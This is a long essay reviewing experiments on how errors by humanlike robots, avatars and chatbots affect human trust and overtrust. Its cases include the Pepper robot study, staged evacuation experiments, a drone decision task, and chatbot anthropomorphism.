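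The avatar made no detectable difference to students' trust, how accurately they used the advice, or their confidence when they accepted it. The informative voice clearly improved all three, while the random one didn't help. Both voices used the same humanlike inflections, so this is fairly strong evidence that the benefit came from information.

The informative voice, however, marked every error and showed whether it was in the ship's type or its heading. There were only two types, so a rising voice on "warship" meant that the ship was a merchant ship. Few real aids could give users this much information, because an aid that could always detect its own errors could usually correct them.

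The avatar's lack of effect is harder to interpret than the voice's benefit. Carter and colleagues gave the avatar a good chance of working by using the robot face, out of ten, that 50 online workers chose as looking most competent and trustworthy. But the camera lens it was compared with also had a man's name and a human voice, so the experiment compared a humanlike aid with a slightly more humanlike one. If a face has an effect as small as the one in Yee and others' meta-analysis, a conventional test on 98 students would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The experiment rules out a large effect of appearance on calibration, but probably not a small one.

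A baggage screener would benefit more from an aid whose voice sounds doubtful about certain suitcases than from one whose face looks confident about all of them.

### The task, the agent's rank and the kind of mistake

In experiments by Eva Wiese's group at George Mason University, people followed humanlike agents more on social tasks and machinelike agents more on analytical ones. People seem to use an agent's appearance to judge how good it is likely to be at the task.

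Maehigashi and colleagues' results partly fit this. Before starting, participants trusted the AI more than the human if they were about to do arithmetic, but not if they were about to judge emotions. The difference between agents in how much trust fell after errors did not clearly depend on the task. Matching an agent's appearance to its task may therefore raise initial trust without making people more forgiving of errors.

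If so, a good match between agent and task could even increase the loss of trust after an error, because people who expect a lot of a calculator at arithmetic, or of a friendly face at reading emotions, have more trust to lose when it gets a simple case wrong. The experiments on task type concern whether people follow advice, so testing this would require a version in which the agents also begin to make errors.

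An agent's position in a team may matter too. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played a simple air-traffic control game with artificial teammates that were humanlike or machinelike and held a higher, equal or lower military rank than the player. The researchers counted accepted recommendations as trust and also asked who was to blame when the shared task failed. Humanlike teammates of low rank were trusted most and blamed least. Blame is closer than trust to what people usually mean by judging an error harshly, and few other experiments in this area measure it. But 31 players are few for an experiment that varied humanlikeness, rank, the difficulty of the mission and whether the vehicles carried people or supplies.

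An aid's mistakes can also be more or less humanlike. An aid with no face might confuse the same pictures that people confuse, or it might miss things that any person would see. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports that people found aids with humanlike mistakes more useful. A possible explanation, which the paper suggests but did not test directly, is that humanlike mistakes seem less severe, so people keep more trust in an aid that makes them.

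Designing an aid this way has a drawback. A program that misses only the knives that screeners also miss would be easy to forgive but of little use. The most valuable aid is right where people are wrong, but such an aid may also make errors that look foolish to them.

### Whether more humanlikeness is always better

De Visser and colleagues' scale is based on the assumption that trust holds up better the more humanlike an agent is. But this may not be true of agents that fall into the "uncanny valley", which the roboticist Masahiro Mori described in 1970. According to Mori, people warm to machines as they become more humanlike, but find them eerie when they are almost human, and warm to them again only when they are nearly indistinguishable from people. If eeriness lowers trust, a realistic avatar could keep less trust than a cartoon or a plain computer.

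In Alipour and colleagues' review, many studies reported that eeriness undermined trust, but others found no significant effect. Most used still pictures or imagined situations with little real interaction, and most measured trust only by asking people. They therefore provide some evidence about first impressions, but little about how people react when an eerie agent gives bad advice.

Most experiments on errors can't show that such a valley exists. Methodologists cited in the review call for at least three levels of humanlikeness, preferably five or more, with separate ratings of how human and how eerie each agent seems. A computer, an avatar and a human just meet the three-level minimum, but the result then depends on which avatar is used. Trust would appear to rise steadily with humanlikeness if the avatar were appealing but to dip if it were eerie, and an experimenter who tested only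 one avatar could not tell which pattern was typical.

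## Robot experiments, including brain and hormone measurements

Most of the agents in the screen experiments could give a wrong answer, but unlike a robot in the same room, they couldn't interrupt anyone or lose track of a conversation. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, point out that robots' failures lead to misunderstandings and socially awkward situations as well as poor results. Someone might forgive a friendly machine for an arithmetic error but still resent it for interrupting.

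In July 2026, a team including Ewart de Visser, first author on *Almost Human*, published a study of this kind of failure. Its result looks like the opposite of the earlier one. One of the researchers said a charming robot pays a "steeper price" for mistakes than a plain one.

### An expressive robot and a motionless one

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk and make decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. A hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it followed the same script but stayed still.

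Each man had three interactions with the robot Pepper in a session of about two and a half hours. Each interaction started with a four-minute chat about topics such as travel or superpowers and continued with two tasks. In one task, the participant imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. Pepper then argued for an item he hadn't chosen. In the other, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could then change his ranking.

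Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions. In the third, its failures were conversational and logical rather than mechanical: it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons for its choices, interrupted the participant and asked him to repeat himself.

The researchers took four kinds of measurement:

- After each interaction, participants answered survey questions about trust and rapport.
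- From video recordings, the researchers counted how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They call this the robot's influence, and it is a measure of reliance.
- A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain, using a technique called functional near-infrared spectroscopy. Active brain areas receive more oxygen-rich blood, and unlike an MRI scanner, the sensor lets people sit up and talk.
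- Saliva samples, taken three times, showed the level of oxytocin, a hormone that people usually associate with bonding.

Neither task had a correct answer, at least for the paintings, so the experiment can show only whether trust and influence changed, not whether participants trusted Pepper too much or too little.

### Did the expressive robot lose more trust?

| Measure | Motionless Pepper, after errors | Expressive Pepper, after errors |
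|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Fell | Fell |
| Influence on decisions | Fell | Fell |
| Activity in prefrontal areas | No matching rise | Rose |
| Oxytocin in saliva | Rose | Rose |
| Link between higher oxytocin and lower trust | Not reliable | Present |
| Link between trust and later decisions | Absent | Present |

Errors greatly reduced the robots' influence on participants, whichever robot made them. humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that the influence score fell 60%, from 0.25 before the errors to 0.10 after. If the score is the proportion of suggestions accepted, participants accepted one in four before the errors and one in ten after.

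Accounts of the study differ on whether trust fell further with the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that it fell "faster and more dramatically". The surveys could hardly have shown a faster fall, because participants filled them in once per interaction and only one interaction contained errors. Drexel University reports a sharp drop for both robots. Four of the researchers also wrote an article for general readers, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), which makes a more modest claim than its title. It says that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains handled the errors.

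The paper's abstract leaves unclear whether expressiveness increased the loss of trust. After describing the loss of trust and influence, Topoglu and colleagues write that expressiveness "amplified these effects", but the findings they then list concern brain activity and its relation to oxytocin. They conclude that expressive design can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust, but they don't report a larger drop in trust ratings. The published evidence therefore supports an effect of expressiveness on how people processed the errors and how closely their decisions followed their trust, but does not clearly show that it made them lose more trust.

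The experiment was also too small to establish that the two drops were equal. With 25 men per robot, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the drops only if that difference was about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

The link between trust and decisions needs similar caution. Participants who trusted the expressive robot less also followed it less afterwards, while trust in the motionless robot did not predict behaviour. But with only 25 men in each group, this difference between the groups may not be reliable. If each man contributed one pair of values, a correlation of 0.50 in one group would be statistically significant, but its difference from a correlation of zero in the other group would fall just short of significance.

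Participants may also have ignored Pepper in the third interaction simply because its arguments had become illogical. A person can reject a bad argument without losing trust in the speaker. This might explain why the motionless robot's influence fell even though the men's trust in it did not predict their decisions. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have Pepper misbehave in the conversation and then give the same good arguments as before.

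### What the brain and hormone measurements add

The team focused on two brain areas. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex helps people track uncertainty and notice when something breaks a rule or an expectation. The medial prefrontal cortex helps them work out what someone else intends. When the expressive robot made a mistake, activity rose in both areas and the two became more closely coordinated. Participants whose brain areas were more closely coordinated had higher oxytocin. Those with higher oxytocin trusted the robot less, and those who trusted it less followed its suggestions less. None of these links appeared with the motionless robot. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people treated the expressive robot's errors as social violations and the motionless robot's errors as malfunctions.

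That is a plausible reading, but these areas are active in many kinds of thinking, so the activity alone doesn't show what participants were thinking about. Listening to a speaker who talks nonsense may simply take more effort when the speaker also gestures and nods. The researchers describe the analyses of the chain as exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns in the data instead of testing a prediction made in advance.

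*Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026) describes later experiments in the same project, in which people did mental and physical tasks with a robot. In the mental tasks, prefrontal activity was higher with the robot that worked properly, which Topoglu attributes to people being more engaged in the task. If activity can rise both when a robot errs in conversation and when it performs a task well, a rise is not by itself a sign of broken trust.

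The oxytocin result surprised the researchers, who had expected a bonding hormone to fall when a partner disappoints. They suggest that oxytocin makes people more alert to social signals, and that this makes them suspicious of a partner who misbehaves. But the experiment only measured oxytocin, so the men who noticed the rudeness most may have had both the largest rise in oxytocin and the largest loss of trust, even if the hormone had no effect on trust. The errors also always came in the third interaction, near the end of a long session, so some of the rise could reflect time in the laboratory. Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses with the order varied and the measurements better separated in time, and found only slight support for the pattern, though the results were in the same direction.

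Experiments that give people oxytocin provide better evidence of what it does. In *A Little Anthropomorphism Goes a Long Way* (2017), de Visser and others gave 84 men either oxytocin or a placebo. The men then worked on a pattern recognition task with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Oxytocin made them trust and follow the avatar more and perform better with it, but made little difference with the computer or the human. The researchers concluded that oxytocin draws people towards a machine's social cues, if it has any. The placebo group trusted and followed the aids less the more humanlike the aids were, which counts against the idea that humanlikeness in itself protects trust.

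Oxytocin was associated with more trust in the 2017 study and less in the 2026 study. The idea that it heightens attention to social cues can explain both results, since an avatar's cues might be reassuring and an interrupting robot's cues are not. But because this explanation allows oxytocin to raise or lower trust, it is hard to disprove unless researchers say in advance which situations should have which effect.

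Even between people, the effect of oxytocin on trust is uncertain. *Oxytocin and Trust* describes an experiment with 677 men who inhaled either oxytocin or salt water. The researchers predicted that oxytocin would raise trust more in men who had minimal social contact with each other, but the results did not confirm this. AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports a positive result from a later trial with 359 men who had a low disposition to trust. Those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to an anonymous partner, according to epocrates. All participants in these four studies were men, so the results may not hold for women.

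### Raised expectations and broken manners

De Visser suggests that the expressive robot loses more trust after an error because its manner leads people to expect more of it than it delivers. This resembles the perfect automation schema, except that the high expectations come from the robot behaving like a person rather than from knowing that it is a machine.

If people simply expect an expressive robot to perform better overall, the effect on trust should be modest. Suppose a participant expects a motionless robot to behave sensibly 80% of the time and an expressive one 90% of the time, and holds each expectation as firmly as if it came from ten trials. Under the simple updating model, six errors in a row lower the expectation to 50% for the motionless robot and 56% for the expressive one, drops of 30 and 34 points. An experiment with 50 people would probably not detect this four-point difference,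 so the similar drops in reported trust don't rule out raised expectations.

In this example, people still trust the expressive robot more than the plain one after a failure, so a designer who cares about trust at that point would choose the expressive version. To show that expressiveness is a disadvantage, researchers would need to find that people trust the expressive robot less than the plain one after a failure.

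People might instead expect an expressive robot to have better manners. Someone who nods and says "uh-huh" appears to be listening, so interrupting contradicts those signals, which a motionless robot doesn't give. If so, expressiveness should make interruptions and irrelevant remarks damage trust more, but have little effect on how people react to a wrong answer to a sum.

The Pepper study may differ from *Almost Human*, where trust held up better with humanlike agents, because the two involved different kinds of error. The agents in the older experiments gave less and less reliable advice, whereas Pepper broke the rules of conversation. People who respond to a humanlike machine as they would to a person may excuse wrong answers as ordinary mistakes but resent rudeness, which they expect anyone to avoid. The same tendency to treat the machine socially could then explain both results.

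Some earlier research fits this. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, cites a study in which people judged a robot more negatively than a human for a failure of ability, but a human more negatively for a failure of honesty or goodwill. In other experiments, participants imagined a runaway trolley that would kill several people unless someone diverted it towards fewer. They blamed humans for diverting it and robots for not diverting it. César Hidalgo and others concluded from similar experiments that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

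The studies differ in other ways, however. Pepper has a face and a humanlike body even when it stands still, so the motionless version was not a plain machine like the computer in *Almost Human*. Participants may have found its motionless stare odd from the start. The expressive version also made listening sounds that the other did not, so the two differed slightly in what they said as well as in how they moved. A direct test would have each version give wrong answers to some participants and interrupt others, then check whether expressiveness helps when the robot gives wrong answers and hurts when it interrupts.

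### When a partner errs and when it takes a risk

Kox and colleagues came close to such a test with a human and a robot. Forty-four students scouted for enemy troops in a virtual landscape that looked like a video game, following a partner that could detect explosives. Half the students had a human soldier as their partner, and the other half had a four-legged robot. An operator in the next room controlled both, and students with the human partner met the operator beforehand.

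The partner first guided the student safely past one explosive. After its second instruction, another went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student did both missions, and the order varied.

Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and principled). They rated it before the explosion, after the explosion and after the explanation. The first two columns of the table average the two missions because the students had not yet heard the explanation.

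| Quality and partner | Before explosion | After explosion | After "weak sensor" | After "quickest route" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, human | 4.00 | 2.35 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Ability, robot | 4.20 | 2.35 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Benevolence, human | 3.95 | 3.10 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Benevolence, robot | 3.90 | 3.25 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, human | 3.95 | 3.05 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Integrity, robot | 4.05 | 3.05 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

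The explosion lowered all three ratings, especially ability. The ratings fell by about the same amount for the human and the robot, and the explanations affected both in nearly the same way. Kox and colleagues had expected the students to forgive the human more readily for an error and the robot more readily for a deliberate risk, but they found neither effect.

The students' reactions depended much more on the reason given for the failure. After the partner blamed a weak sensor, its perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to where they started. After it admitted to choosing the quickest route, perceived benevolence fell further, ending 1.1 points lower than after the sensor explanation. The event was the same in both missions, so the difference must come from the partner's explanation. Students apparently judged the robot by its intentions, just as they did the human, which Hidalgo's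 conclusion would not predict.

Ratings of ability fell by 1.65 points for the human partner and 1.85 for the robot, but the difference of 0.2 is imprecise. If individual drops had a standard deviation of about 0.9, similar to that of the ratings themselves, the margin of error is about half a point either way. The robot's ratings could have fallen noticeably more than the human's, or somewhat less.

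The human partner also may not have seemed very human. Students rated its humanlikeness 2.7 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the robot. Both partners spoke through a headset and could not hear a reply. Kox and colleagues suggest that the difference between a human and a robot might have felt more important if the human partner had been a real soldier who could be hurt by the explosion.

The "weak sensor" explanation let students blame the sensor instead of the partner. In their written answers, some distinguished between the two, and one wrote that the human partner had trusted his device. They made the same distinction for the robot, although its sensor was part of it. People may forgive a machine more readily if they can blame a component and still think well of the rest. This would be harder for students with the all-or-none belief that an error means the whole machine is broken, so they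 should have been less forgiving after hearing about the sensor.

### Errors that people overlook, and errors they imagine

People can also respond to failures that the experimenter didn't plan. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares an industrial robot arm was moving towards. The robot's screen showed a pair of simple eyes, two arrows or nothing. The eyes and arrows pointed to the wrong square in two of the 14 trials in the second block, and to the correct square in all other trials.

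The researchers expected these two errors to damage trust most in the robot with eyes, but also expected trust in that robot to recover better. Instead, trust rose by a similar amount in all three groups after the block with errors, and rose again after the last block.

This does not show that people forgave the robot, because only nine of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed that these cues had been wrong, and most said they had rarely or never used them. The experiment was also a weak test of humanlikeness. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how humanlike the robot looked at 12 with eyes, 9 with arrows and 9 with a blank screen, and the differences were not statistically significant.

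The arm moved correctly but not always in a straight line, and 11 participants thought this was a fault. Trust fell after the first block, which contained no errors, perhaps because the movement looked wrong until people got used to it. One participant suspected the robot of "faking" a move towards the wrong square, and others thought it had changed its mind at the last moment or moved that way on purpose. Some participants therefore attributed intentions to an arm that had no face and did not talk with them. This suggests that the line between a malfunction and a social violation may depend less on humanlike design than the Pepper study suggests.

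The eyes were still useful. People who saw them looked at the correct square about 0.4 seconds sooner than people who saw a blank screen, although they did not choose it significantly faster. Like the informative voice in Carter and colleagues' periscope experiment, this humanlike feature helped most clearly by giving people information.

### Politeness, charm and competence

Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a study of the humanoid assistant BERT2. It suggests that users are likely to trust an assistant more if it is expressive and communicative, even if it makes mistakes. But a communicative robot may both tell people what it is doing and seem friendly, and either could raise trust.

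The same study suggested that some users might lie to such a robot to avoid hurting its feelings. This is a problem for measuring trust with surveys. If participants in the Pepper experiment rated the expressive robot more kindly than they really felt, its trust ratings would understate the damage to trust. Such studies would benefit from also recording decisions, as Topoglu and colleagues did.

Politeness seems to make up for very little when a robot with a practical job makes errors. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds. One used a mobile robot and the other a robot arm, and neither looked human. The polite version of each robot greeted people, offered them choices and did not impose its actions. The strict version did none of this, but was not rude. Participants liked the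 polite robot best when it made no errors, but in both studies they rated a strict robot that made no errors above a polite one that did.

This ranking shows that correctness mattered more than politeness to these users. It doesn't show that errors lowered the polite robot's ratings more, because that would require comparing how far each version's ratings fell. Kumar and colleagues note that the results may be specific to practical tasks and technically skilled users. But they describe an earlier study with older adults, which also found that a friendly manner did not make up for a robot's errors.

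The kind of error may matter more than the kind of robot. In another study in their review, people found a robot that made errors unrelated to the task more likable than one that made no errors, and no less intelligent. Pepper's irrelevant remarks might also have made it more likable if it had not been interrupting people and arguing badly. But people can like a robot without trusting it, and neither liking nor trust necessarily determines what they do. Kumar and colleagues cite one experiment in which people rated a faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy than a faultless one, but its errors did not affect how well they performed the task of following it.

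## Simulated emergencies in which people follow a robot that has erred

In several staged emergencies, people have followed a robot that they had just watched fail. The perfect automation schema doesn't predict this, since people who turn away from machines that make mistakes should do so most readily when their safety depends on it. A tendency to forgive humanlike machines can explain only part of this behavior, because many people also followed robots that looked nothing like a person.

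### A guide robot that lost its way

In the best-known study, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), Georgia Tech researchers staged a fire for 42 volunteers, most of them students. Each volunteer followed an "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden experimenter, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. The robot took some volunteers straight there but led others into the wrong room and round in circles first.

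Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it guide badly.

In a smaller test, the robot pointed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. The Daily Dot reports that two went in and two others stayed with the robot instead of evacuating.

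The main result does not rule out an effect of the earlier errors. If everyone follows the robot, their decisions don't show whether some of them trusted it less. The group that saw the errors also had only 13 people. If such errors stopped one person in five from following, all 13 would still follow about 5% of the time.

The smoke also makes the result harder to interpret. It filled the hallway the volunteers had come through, so a back exit may have looked sensible whatever the robot did. The researchers would have needed a group with smoke but no robot to test this. However, the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) notes that people in emergencies sometimes ignore nearby exits in favour of the entrance they know. If the volunteers had that tendency, they followed the robot despite it.

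### Why earlier errors mattered in a computer maze

Some of the same researchers had found nearly the reverse in an online experiment. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes that resembled offices, and before each maze they chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot either went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, took a roundabout route of about 90 seconds, or led participants to a corner with no exit and stopped. Some participants earned a bonus for getting out quickly, and others had to get out in time to survive in the game.

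Reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot performed poorly. People's choices about whether to use the robot largely matched the trust they reported, with a correlation of 0.745. If half the participants had used the robot and half had said they trusted it, this correlation would mean that about 87% gave an answer consistent with their choice. However, they answered after finishing the maze, so some may have adjusted their answer to fit what they had done.

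Differences between the two tasks could explain why errors mattered in one and had no visible effect in the other. The maze robot failed at finding an exit and then offered to find another. The robot in the building failed at finding a conference room, which is weaker evidence about whether it knows the fire exits. People seem to make this distinction to some extent. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, only about a third of a difference in participants' ratings of an AI assistant carried over from one task to the next.

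The timing of the choice may also matter. Maze participants decided about the robot before they set off, when declining it took one click. The volunteers in the building opened a door and found the robot already giving directions. Even in the maze, people could be slow to abandon a robot once they were following it. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner dropped this kind of failure from the experiment because people took so long to realise anything was wrong.

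Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) write in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that their experiments partly support and partly conflict with their theory, which defines trust in terms of risk.

### Random advice about whom to kill

People may also give up a correct answer because a robot disagrees. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this in a simulated drone mission. They first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

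The robot described itself as fallible. In fact it agreed or disagreed at random over 12 trials, and participants never learned who was right.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final answer correct when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

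Participants in both experiments would have done much better by ignoring the robot. Holbrook and colleagues describe a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, and suggest that people might have realized that a robot that disagreed half the time was faulty.

Participants could not reliably have told the random robot from one that was right 90% of the time by how often it agreed with them. Someone who is right 65% of the time would agree with the more accurate robot on about 62% of trials, if their errors were independent. That is seven or eight trials out of 12, compared with six for the random robot. Participants in the online experiment also rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves (3.78 out of 5, against 2.85). Given that mistaken belief, it was reasonable for them to change their answers.

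This study is weaker evidence against the perfect automation schema than the Georgia Tech fire experiment. The robot made many errors, but participants never saw any of them, so nothing contradicted any high expectations they had.

Humanlikeness made little difference, and if anything, conversation mattered more than a human shape. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid had about the same influence as its image on a screen. Online, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a boxlike machine that spoke in the same way, and 65.1% with the same machine giving its verdicts only as text.

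Even the 2.8-point gap between the humanoid and the least humanlike machine is uncertain, because the published percentages imply a margin of error of at least 4.5 points either way. Holbrook and colleagues did find a statistically significant effect, but their test compared the robots' influence when they agreed and when they disagreed with participants, so the result also depended on the rare cases in which people changed their answer after the robot had agreed. Participants also saw little difference in how humanlike the designs were, with average ratings ranging from 2.30 to 2.61 out of 5.

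### Following a robot towards a virtual fire

A newer study from the same laboratory at the University of California, Merced, found a much larger effect of humanlikeness. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five participants in virtual reality followed a robot into danger after it got lost and admitted its mistakes. Hong (홍, 2026) describes the study, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, in more detail in the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*.

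About 300 students took part. The simulation began in a detailed copy of the real laboratory and went on to a fire or a shooting. In the fire, students smelled smoke from a device around the neck and felt warmth from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot had already taken two wrong turns and admitted them. When it announced an emergency and told students to follow, 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

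In a simulated emergency, 69% of students followed a humanoid robot and 49% followed one without a human shape. If about 100 students met each robot, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it is probably real but could be much smaller. Students who liked the robot were also more likely to follow it into danger.

The most informative comparison may be with a robot that switched itself off when the emergency began. Every student in that group fled or hid. They evidently noticed the danger and could find safety by themselves, so the other students went towards the fire because the robot directed them there.

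The study is less informative about the effect of the robot's errors. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), the group's earlier description of its virtual-reality system, presents a very similar experiment about a shooting, in which the robot makes two navigation errors in every condition. Without a comparison group whose robot made no errors, one can't tell whether the errors made students less likely to follow it. If 85% of students would have followed a faultless robot, the errors reduced following by 26 percentage points, but if only 60% would have, the errors made almost no difference.

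For the same reason, the humanoid's advantage is a difference in level. It may have lost less trust after its wrong turns, as de Visser and colleagues' account predicts, or students may have been readier to follow it from the start. The 2023 design would help distinguish these explanations, because participants rate how likable and intelligent the robot seems both before and after its errors. The robot's admissions might also have repaired some trust, as apologies sometimes do. Whatever the explanation, the advantage didn't benefit the students, since following the robot was misuse. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Colin Holbrook, who leads the laboratory, recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some settings.

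### Why people followed

Stress might strengthen people's tendency to follow a robot, but they also follow without much of it. The UC Merced researchers argue that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them look for someone to rely on. In the drone task, however, people could study the image for as long as they liked, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. Maze participants were racing a clock, yet they turned away from a robot that had failed, so time pressure doesn't always make people follow.

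People may also follow the robot because they treat it as an authority. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested this about their guide robot, whose label and lights made it look official. Holbrook also describes people who feel they are no longer responsible because the robot is in charge. In the drone task, participants who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests they believed in its competence and were not simply deferring to it. However, they rated its intelligence after the task, so some may have rated it highly to justify having listened to it.

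A lack of other guidance explains little of why people follow a robot that has erred. The Georgia Tech volunteers could see exit signs, and the UC Merced students whose robot shut down needed no guide. In the 2023 design, other people flee through the nearby exits. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) studied a simulated evacuation in which a crowd moved one way and the robot pointed another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions.

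Participants may have followed the robot because they trusted the experimenters, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Commenters on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, argued that the Georgia Tech volunteers were only trusting the robot's designers not to kill them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers thought volunteers might also have felt in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or believed they had to follow to complete the experiment.

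The UC Merced group designed its simulation to reduce this problem. In the 2023 version, participants first explore a building freely, and the robot tells them that they can use any exit they see. This should make them less likely to think that the experiment requires them to follow the robot, but they may still assume that following it is safe. The group with the switched-off robot can't resolve this either, because students without instructions have nothing to do except escape, even if they see the simulation as a game.

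Some evidence suggests that people were not merely being obedient. In the Georgia Tech study, people began to doubt the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Such errors should not have mattered if they had followed it only to please the experimenters. But this evidence comes from a handful of people, and people have good reason to avoid a doorway blocked by furniture, no matter who directs them to it.

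### Stated trust and behaviour under pressure

These experiments show why a trust rating may be a poor guide to what someone will do in an emergency. Ratings and choices agreed closely in the maze, but in the laboratory version of the drone task, people who changed their answer to match the robot's were still unsure that it was right. They were no more confident afterwards (48.4 out of 100) than before (48.9).

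This gap could be rational. If people compare an aid with themselves, as Dzindolet's group argued, they may keep following a robot they trust much less than before, as long as they trust their own guess even less. Under pressure, people may also rate their own judgement lower, which would make them willing to overlook more errors. The experiments did not test this directly. Doing so would require asking people how much they trust both the robot and themselves after its mistake but before the alarm.

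### From staged danger to real danger

Researchers can't put people in real danger to see whom they follow. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that even a convincing simulated emergency is hard to create, because participants know they are in an experiment and an ethics board has to approve it.

Virtual reality seems to be a fair substitute for a physical mock evacuation. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared the two in matched buildings and found similar exit choices, evacuation times and levels of trust in the robot. But participants in both could assume that the experimenters would keep them safe, so these similarities do not show that either method predicts behaviour in a real fire.

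Comparisons between robots may carry over to real emergencies better than the percentages do. Suppose that 30% of the UC Merced students would have followed any robot because they knew the fire was not real. Among the rest, about 56% would have followed the humanoid and 27% the other robot. Both figures are lower than the published ones, but the gap is wider, at 29 points instead of 20. This assumes that both robots seemed equally likely to be part of a staged emergency, which may not be true because one was a talking humanoid.

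The simulations would be more convincing if participants faced real consequences. In 2023, the UC Merced group was adding a full-body suit that stimulates nerves and muscles so that virtual injuries would cause real pain. Participants would then have a reason to avoid the gunman even if they knew nobody could die.

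## Errors by humanlike chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is hard to place on de Visser and colleagues' scale from computer to human. It has no face or body, but it replies in fluent, personal language. Even a version without a name or picture is therefore fairly humanlike.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues' *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports two experiments. In one, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The researchers told participants that it was a chatbot and instructed the chatbot not to pose as a human. Almost 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. When participants explained what had made it seem human or not, they most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well it understood their perspective (24%) and how fast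 it responded (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. Almost any modern chatbot converses smoothly, so it is hard to create a machinelike one for comparison without making it perform worse.

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a much simpler program than today's chatbots, which turned people's statements into questions by matching keywords. Erdal (2025) recounts in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* that Weizenbaum was surprised when even some users who knew how the program worked treated it as a competent partner. But ELIZA mostly asked questions, so it had little chance to misinform anyone. Modern chatbots answer questions by generating plausible text, and a false answer can read just as well as a true one. Erdal mentions a Norwegian municipality whose report on closing eight schools cited eleven sources that did not exist, because its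 writers had relied on ChatGPT.

### Errors that users do not notice

A chatbot's error can't lower trust if nobody notices it. The baggage screener can see the knife in the suitcase, but someone who asks a chatbot about a disease usually has nothing similar to check the answer against.

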